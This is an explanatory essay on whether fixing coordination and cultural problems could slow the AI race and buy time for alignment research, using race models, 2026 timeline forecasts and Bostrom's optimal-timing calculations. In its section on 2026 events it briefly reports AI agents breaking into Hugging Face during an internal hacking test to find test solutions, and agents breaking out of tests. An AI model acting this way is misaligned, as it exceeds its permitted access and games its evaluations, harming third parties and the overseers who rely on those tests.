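# Would fixing coordination and cultural problems buy time for AI alignment research?

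## What would it mean to buy time for alignment research by fixing society?

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Those who worry about advanced AI often say this work is short of time, because companies may build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. One proposed remedy, called "social repair" here, is to help societies coordinate better, reason better in public and trust their own institutions more. Proponents argue that this would ease the pressure on alignment research and also lower the risk of war, pandemics and other catastrophes.

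Two writers debated the proposal in a 2022 thread on the forum LessWrong for questions about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. One argued that coordination problems should come first because they worsen nearly every existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of ruin beyond recovery), listing nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, climate change and AGI. Work on coordination would also relieve suffering today, and it seemed comparatively tractable to this writer. Because fixing coordination would reduce so many risks at once, the writer argued, it would always have a larger effect than work on any one of them.

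The other writer objected to "always". Better coordination has a small effect on every risk and direct work has a larger effect on one, so the choice depends on how much each risk contributes to the total. Direct work on AI probably does more good if AI accounts for most of the risk, while coordination looks better if pandemics, nuclear war and climate change carry comparable shares. The writer would reconsider on learning that AI is less dangerous than it seems, that alignment research is further along than it seems, or that AI is so dangerous that nobody can solve alignment and coordination is the only way out.

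Neither writer mentioned time, but social improvements that delayed dangerous AI would help alignment research even if all the risk came from AI.

### Coordination problems and cultural problems

In a coordination problem, each party acts on its own incentives and helps produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. One standard example is fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. Another is regions that keep cutting taxes to draw businesses from one another, until every region collects less revenue and the businesses are roughly where they started. AI development may have the same structure. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between caution (holding a system back until the safety work is finished) and rushing.

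| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The numbers are invented and represent how much each developer likes the result, after accounting for the danger of an accident. If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so without either making a mistake, they both rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. A penalty of more than 1 point for rushing would make caution the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. An enforceable agreement would have to supply that penalty, and somebody would have to be able to detect rushing and be willing to punish it.

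Real payoffs may differ. If developers feared accidents more, the 4 might fall to 2.5. Caution would then be A's best reply to a cautious rival, though rushing would still be the best reply to a rushing one. Each developer would hold back without a penalty if it were confident that the other would too, but distrust alone can produce a race that neither wants.

Distrust of that kind is a cultural problem, meaning a widely shared habit, value or belief that leads a society to worse decisions. Short-term thinking is another. If voters reward visible spending and resent paying for disasters that have not happened, their government will run down its stock of protective equipment between epidemics. A third is poor public reasoning, such as judging a warning about an AI system by the political party of whoever gave it. Cultural problems need different remedies from coordination problems. New incentives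 can get two suspicious parties to cooperate without changing what either believes, but a cultural problem persists until enough people think or behave differently.

### Calendar time and effective time

"Buying time" can mean lengthening the period before dangerously capable AI exists (calendar time) or increasing the useful safety work people do within that period (effective time). In the simplest model, the total work done is W = r × T, where T is the number of years available and r is the useful work per year. If T is 4 years and r is 100 units per year, researchers finish 400 units. Adding a fifth year brings the total to 500, and so does raising r to 125 without any delay.

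The model treats calendar time and effective time as interchangeable, but only extra calendar time prolongs the world's exposure to background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than advanced AI. An extra year also adds nothing if r falls to zero, which could happen if funders lose interest once the deadline recedes.

The argument for social repair can contain four claims, and a person may accept any of them without the rest.

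One effect would be less racing, which means cutting safety work to reach a capability before a rival. Developers and governments would have less reason to race if they could make agreements and trust one another to keep them. Capabilities would then arrive later, and more safety work would be done in each year before they did. This assumes that rivalry sets the pace, but a developer with no competitors might still hurry to make money.

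A calmer world might also have less need to hurry towards advanced AI. Part of the technology's appeal is that it might cure diseases, end poverty or protect a country from a hostile neighbour, and people who suffered less from these problems would lose less by waiting. Lower background risk would reduce the need to hurry further, because each year of waiting would be less dangerous.

The claim about better use of the time is that fixing society would add only effective time, meaning that more useful safety work would get done before advanced AI arrives, without delaying its arrival. Institutions that reason well would fund more promising research and act on warnings sooner, and developers on better terms with each other would share safety results they now keep to themselves.

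Finally, a well-run society might get by with imperfect alignment, because competent regulators and companies that admit their mistakes could catch a faulty system early and withdraw it. This would reduce the work that researchers must finish before the deadline rather than give them more time. It also assumes that people can still switch the system off when they find the fault.

### Where the idea comes from

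The terms "broad" and "targeted" are a little older than the popular version of the argument. Beckstead's philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), used them to distinguish two kinds of attempts to influence the distant future. Beckstead's talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), described targeted attempts as concentrating on specific pivotal challenges and broad ones as enhancing humanity's capacity to deal with whatever challenges come. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) describes targeted changes as very important in a narrow range of scenarios and general ones as useful in many.

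EA Forum's reference entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* notes that the word "broad" conflates the number of causal steps between an action and its effect with the number of separate paths by which the effect can come about. Promoting peace has many of both. Distributing bed nets has a single path with very few steps: somebody hands out the net, somebody hangs it up, and it keeps the mosquitoes off. Social repair, as its advocates usually describe it, resembles promoting peace. An inspection agreement between two AI developers also improves coordination, but it is much closer to distributing bed nets. Some of the disagreement over whether "fixing coordination" could buy time probably comes from the two sides picturing different kinds of work. Which kind achieves more for the same effort is a separate dispute.

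*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a Slate Star Codex essay, is the source of a well-known image of coordination failure. Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for competition in which everybody gives up something of value to get ahead, and everybody ends up in the same relative position but worse off. Alexander calls these situations, which include arms races, "multipolar traps". The case for social repair draws on this essay, but Alexander does not expect reformed institutions to win. Alexander thinks an authoritarian society that suppressed the competition at home would probably be unable to compete with unconstrained civilizations abroad, and hopes instead for a "Gardener", an entity that optimizes for human values. If the Gardener is a machine, somebody has to align it before it can solve the coordination problems, whereas the case for social repair proposes fixing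 society first.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* replied that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that the outlook improves if people are assumed to be even slightly unselfish, say 95 percent selfish instead of entirely so. As a rough test using the payoff table, suppose that a 95 percent selfish developer gives its rival's result about a twentieth of the weight it gives its own. When A rushes against a cautious B, A gains 1 point and B loses 2, so A would have to care at least half as much about B as about itself to prefer caution. In a single encounter, a weight of a twentieth would be enough only if B lost at least about twenty times what A gained. The optimistic view therefore depends on some further condition, such as repeated dealings in which each side can answer caution with caution.

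### How much time there may be

Forecasts from 2026 run from a few months to several decades. Forecasters disagree, but they are also predicting different events.

The nearest dates come from a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised those dates in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human research team working without AI.

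In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which surveys specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. There, AGI means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

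| Forecast | Event | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026: Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026: Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (10–90%) |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 (10–90%) |
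| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026: Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (10–90%) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: all authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2027 to 2045 (25–75%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | AGI | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (25–75%) |

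An automated coder could in principle arrive in 2027 and AGI not until 2050, if the remaining kinds of work prove much harder to automate than programming. Few people with short timelines expect so long a gap. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For alignment research, the superhuman AI researcher is probably the milestone to watch, because a company could have it design its own successors before anyone had established that it was trustworthy.

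The November forecast relies heavily on one piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a figure by November. They published quickly and warn of possible errors in the modelling. Outsiders also cannot check all of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, as Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi accepts the direction of the change but not its full size, and in *Quickly, There’s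 No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work at these companies is messier than benchmark tasks, and the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than short-timeline forecasts imply. METR's estimate concerns only Anthropic, and Naam uses little if any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

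Forecasters' track records are some evidence against the late dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. However, 18 months of results are weak evidence about 2050, and forecasters who expect early dates have changed their estimates in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026).

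Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so its early median dates estimate how much time there is if nobody buys more. An agreement among a handful of developers could conceivably take effect before those dates and push them back. Better schooling or a slow recovery of public trust would need a timeline closer to the expert panel's 2050.

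## Would better coordination slow the race to build advanced AI?

A real developer can choose how cautious to be. It decides how many tests to run, how long to hold a system back and how many people to put on safety work, and each of these decisions may reduce its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this choice, and a lot of later work on AI races cites it. The model can be used to calculate how much more careful rivals become when they mind each other's success less.

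### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

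In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins the race and builds the AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds it safely. They call e "enmity", which is how much each team minds another's safe victory. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Trust and culture affect the race through enmity. Enmity is high for a government that expects a rival state to use AI against it, and for a company whose staff believe that only they would handle the technology responsibly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But enmity here covers everything a team loses when a rival succeeds, including sales. Homeland Security Newswire notes in *Big AI Wants to Slow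 Down AI Research* that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. Better relations between the two manufacturers would probably not have removed that pressure.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to slightly below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

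s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. The results for a lead of 0.2 are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0.8 or more | 0% |

At an enmity of 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, and the leader can take only as many as its lead allows without falling behind. At lower enmity, the runner-up would rather see a careful rival win than win recklessly itself, so it takes some precautions too. The leader can then add equal precautions of its own without losing its lead.

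The formula also implies that more trust helps little in a very close race. If the lead is only 0.02, enmity has to fall to 0.04 before the chance of disaster drops to 50 percent, and with no lead, the leader takes no precautions unless enmity is zero. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks American frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the essay that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If a few months is a small lead in the model's terms, trust between these companies would have to improve enormously to make much difference.

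### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, µ. The higher the ceiling, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

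| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. Merging teams is therefore usually a good way to reduce the danger, and it doesn't require the rest of society to change.

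Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that does not know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. This complicates the case for social repair, since people who want more trust usually want more openness as well. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

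Their result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, with no chance to respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which gives both a reason to hold back. If firms can hide their newest systems for a while, one that speeds up can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

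The two results can both be true because they involve different kinds of information. A company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas one that can check that its rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states competing over a dangerous military technology and also finds that information can increase or reduce competition, with states competing less when they discover they are far apart. Ideally, an inspection scheme for AI companies would confirm that they were keeping an agreement without revealing exactly who was ahead.

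### From safety to speed

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model: every team has the same enmity towards every other, teams know capabilities exactly or not at all, and the race jumps straight to its end point with no back-and-forth. For the question of buying time, the most serious omission is how long the race takes. The score determines who finishes first, but not when. A more careful leader would presumably finish later, but the model doesn't show whether the delay would be a week or a decade.

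*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long the race would last. In its model, three companies start from the automated coder and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that this would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three companies to the same research effort, set at the level best for their joint profits, the period would lengthen to 69 months. With only two companies racing, it would last about 28 months.

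In this model, companies race because each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and because finishing early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures the combined strength of these incentives by how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept it. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.3.

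Those proportions partly result from Gan's choice to set the pull of the prize so that racing companies devote half their computing power to research. They also depend on how dangerous Gan assumes AI is. With a 25 percent starting chance of catastrophe, the prize explains less than half of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of dividing up that gap.

In Gan's model, a company would break a voluntary pledge to slow down even if it were certain that the others would keep theirs, because it would gain by pulling ahead, so trust alone would not make the pledge hold. If one company cut its research almost to nothing, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. That would achieve 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Better relations between the companies might make such a rule easier to negotiate, but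 it would still have to be binding.

Trust matters much more in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each of two firms prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. Two AI executives expressed roughly this preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

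In this model, both firms keep going until disaster strikes if trust is low. At middling levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. Better monitoring can backfire at middling levels, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before it stops too. The incentive to stop early returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

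However, "trust" here means only one firm's belief that the other is rational rather than a fanatic that will never stop. A company could reach that belief through years of dealings with a competitor, or because an auditor it respects has inspected the competitor on site, even if the public's trust in institutions kept falling.

In the earlier payoff table, Gan's companies would get 4 for rushing past a cautious rival, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* would get only 2.5 when the danger is high. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, self-interested firms pace themselves, moving only as fast as safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Evidence that the risk is high could therefore slow a race even if nobody became more trusting. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms then give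 up less by keeping to its speed.

Limited experimental evidence also suggests that people's circumstances matter more than their character. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, and those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict their later choices once the researchers accounted for their position and the history of play. The participants were playing a simplified game, and a company with investors and a safety department may behave differently.

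Hostility probably matters more between states than between companies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology. In the model, if rivals are only moderately adversarial, a state that is behind will not deploy the technology before catching up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Reducing that fear would reduce enmity, in much the sense Armstrong and colleagues define it, and would take diplomacy on a scale that no company can manage.

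### What slowed AI companies in 2026

Companies took some steps to slow down in 2026, and we can use their stated reasons to check whether anything like social repair was involved.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. They had concluded that the site might hold solutions to the test. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

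More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They said their companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about how much control they wanted. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

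On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that an additional year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all expressed support. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the danger. The essay followed several incidents involving AI agents, and came days after an Anthropic scientist, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the companies might not be able to control what they were building.

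In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia agreed to internal safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it, though the audits might still make development safer. If the audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would race faster.

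In October, Anthropic introduced a new Claude model, OpenAI a new ChatGPT interface and Google a workplace agent, all within two days, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Google had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed the longest announced delay of a single training run. In the second part of his essay, he said Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

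UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, and Amodei asked Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans that would rise as safety methods improve. They did not explain what would happen to a company that exceeded the limits.

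| Step in 2026 | What prompted it | Joint or unilateral | Delay it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Rising risk from internal testing, soon after the Hugging Face breach | Unilateral | Two weeks for some training, plus a hold on the largest run |
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Prospect of automated AI research | Joint, by employees of rival companies | None directly |
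| Amodei's call for an extra year or two, September | Incidents and better evidence about current models | One person's proposal, with support from three rivals | None directly |
| White House accord, September | Calls to restrain frontier development | Joint | None |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Security and alignment standards; no incident, according to Amodei | Unilateral | At least six weeks |
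| Anthropic's waiting rule, November | Prospect of AI that builds its own successors | Unilateral | 14 days per frontier model, for capabilities research only |
| Altman and Brockman's proposed limits, November | Fear of losing human control | Unilateral proposal | None |

Every measurable delay was unilateral, and the joint steps produced none. This fits the models fairly well. A company with a lead of a few months can delay six weeks and still be in front, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*. The delays also can't simply be added together, because dangerous AI arrives when the fastest company builds it. If Google or a Chinese developer builds it first, Anthropic's six-week delay may not have postponed it at all.

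Six weeks is also about a ninth of a year, and Amodei had asked for one or two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even one or two years would fall far short. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down.

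Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and it kept releasing products throughout. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because lying in a prospectus has legal consequences.

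The stated reasons were incidents and narrow incentives. Agents broke out of tests, employees resigned, and companies saw automated research approaching and worried about theft of their models. Nobody involved credited greater public trust or a general improvement in reasoning. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and critics called the executives' informal agreement a cartel. The executives also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies are letting evaluators in while withholding some of that access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

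Culture did play some part, though on a small scale. The employees who signed the statement work for competing companies but share a professional worry about what they are building, which probably made it easier for their chief executives to agree in public. A few thousand specialists can develop a norm like this much faster than a whole country can.

The stated reasons also don't rule out weak institutions as a cause of such a small response. A government better at acting on warnings might have turned the July break-in into a binding rule by December. The prospectus is a modest example of older institutions already helping. Securities law isn't about AI, but it gave a sceptical outsider a reason to believe that a company had really slowed down.

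## Would a less troubled world have less reason to hurry?

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them, so many people would die because of a long delay. Waiting could also mean more harm from wars and pandemics, which a well-aligned superintelligence might help prevent. Fixing some of these problems without AI would therefore give even a developer with no rivals less reason to hurry.

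### Background risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A "state risk" lasts as long as people stay in a certain condition, such as the risk of nuclear war each year in a world with nuclear weapons. People run a "step risk" once, when they make a particular change. Background risk is a state risk, and transition risk, the chance of catastrophe in the move to superhuman AI, is a step risk. A background risk of 0.5 percent a year adds up to about 22 percent over 50 years.

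Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also treat the two separately. They start from the idea that the world is in a "time of perils", in which civilization will either become stable or perish. If background risk were the only danger in such a period, hurrying through it would be safer. Waiting helps only if leaving the period carries its own risk and that risk shrinks with time.

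### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, balances the two risks. Let b be the yearly background risk of extinction, and p(t) the probability that a superintelligence built in year t is aligned. Success ends background risk for good, and failure means extinction. The chance that humanity survives until year t is e^(−bt), so the chance that it survives and then succeeds is

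W(t) = e^(−bt) × p(t).

Differentiating gives W′(t) = e^(−bt) × [p′(t) − b × p(t)], which is positive as long as

p′(t) / p(t) > b.

Humanity should keep waiting as long as the chance of a safe transition grows by a larger proportion each year than background risk takes away, and stop waiting when the two are equal.

Suppose transition risk, q, starts at 20 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year. Then p = 1 − q and p′ = 0.1q, so waiting should stop when 0.1q / (1 − q) = b, or q = b / (0.1 + b). If b is 0.5 percent, waiting should stop when transition risk has fallen to 4.8 percent, which takes about 14 years.

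| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | None | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 14 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |

Cutting background risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percent makes it worth waiting another 16 years, but the longer wait accounts for less than a third of the benefit. If humanity lowered the risk this much and still launched after 14 years, its chance of success would rise from 89 to 94 percent. Waiting the extra 16 years would add about 2 points. In this model, a safer world helps mostly because humanity is more likely to survive the wait, and only secondarily because it can wait longer.

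The model also assumes that aligned AI would remove all background risk. If countries could still fight each other after a successful transition, hurrying would achieve less and the best wait would be longer.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom counts individual deaths as well as extinction. He uses a "person-affecting" standard, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the alternative, which also counts future generations, to another paper.

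The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy of people who always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, it gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

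A launch can also be delayed while safety work continues. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises life expectancy under a range of assumptions, some of which are below.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
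| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no reason to wait longer.

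With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months, compared with 14 years in the example from Binder's model. The delays differ because Bostrom counts each person's risk of dying as background risk, while Binder counts the risk of extinction. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, five times the extinction risk in Binder's example. At a background risk of 2.5 percent, Binder's model gives no delay. After an eight-month delay, the AI would still have about a 19 percent chance of killing everybody at launch.

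Bostrom adds several refinements, most of which change the best delay by a few years. With an initial risk of 50 percent and yearly progress of 10 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, and drops to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. It goes back up to 8.4 if each extra year of life also matters a little less than the last.

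Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and pausing before wide deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a less troubled world, with less reason to hurry, should lengthen that pause rather than slow down earlier.

### How much difference lower mortality makes

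Bostrom also varies the death rate during that final pause. The table below uses his scenario in which AGI becomes possible after five years, AI risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, and safety research speeds up for a little over a year afterwards. The first column gives the death rate from the moment AGI becomes possible.

| Death rate during the pause | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
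|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Stays the same | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Falls by 97% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
| Falls by 97%, and people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |

A lower death rate lengthens the pause, which supports the argument for social repair. But a 97 percent fall would take something close to a cure for ageing, and even that adds only about five years in most of the riskier cases. The pause grows by decades only if people also care a good deal about the distant future and AI starts out extremely dangerous.

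Smaller improvements lengthen the best delay in the simplest version of Bostrom's model, where the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Halving the death rate lengthens the delay from eight months to about six and a half years. Lowering the rate from 2.5 to 2.1 percent a year adds about 17 months. The same cut of 0.4 percentage points added 16 years in Binder's model, because it removed most of the background risk there.

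So which repairs matter depends on whose future is at stake. If the concern is humanity's survival, preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics makes a long wait much more attractive. But most of the danger to people alive today comes from ageing and illness, which better institutions or more public trust would reduce only slowly. Better institutions might help by funding medical research well, and Bostrom points out that the benefit would begin before the treatments did. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay might make sense, because they would lose less from it than they would from a ten-year delay now.

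Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall around the time AGI becomes possible. Less advanced AI might help people make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war, whereas new medicines have to go through trials before they can save many lives. A higher death rate would shorten the best pause, so social repair could be useful simply by preventing that rise.

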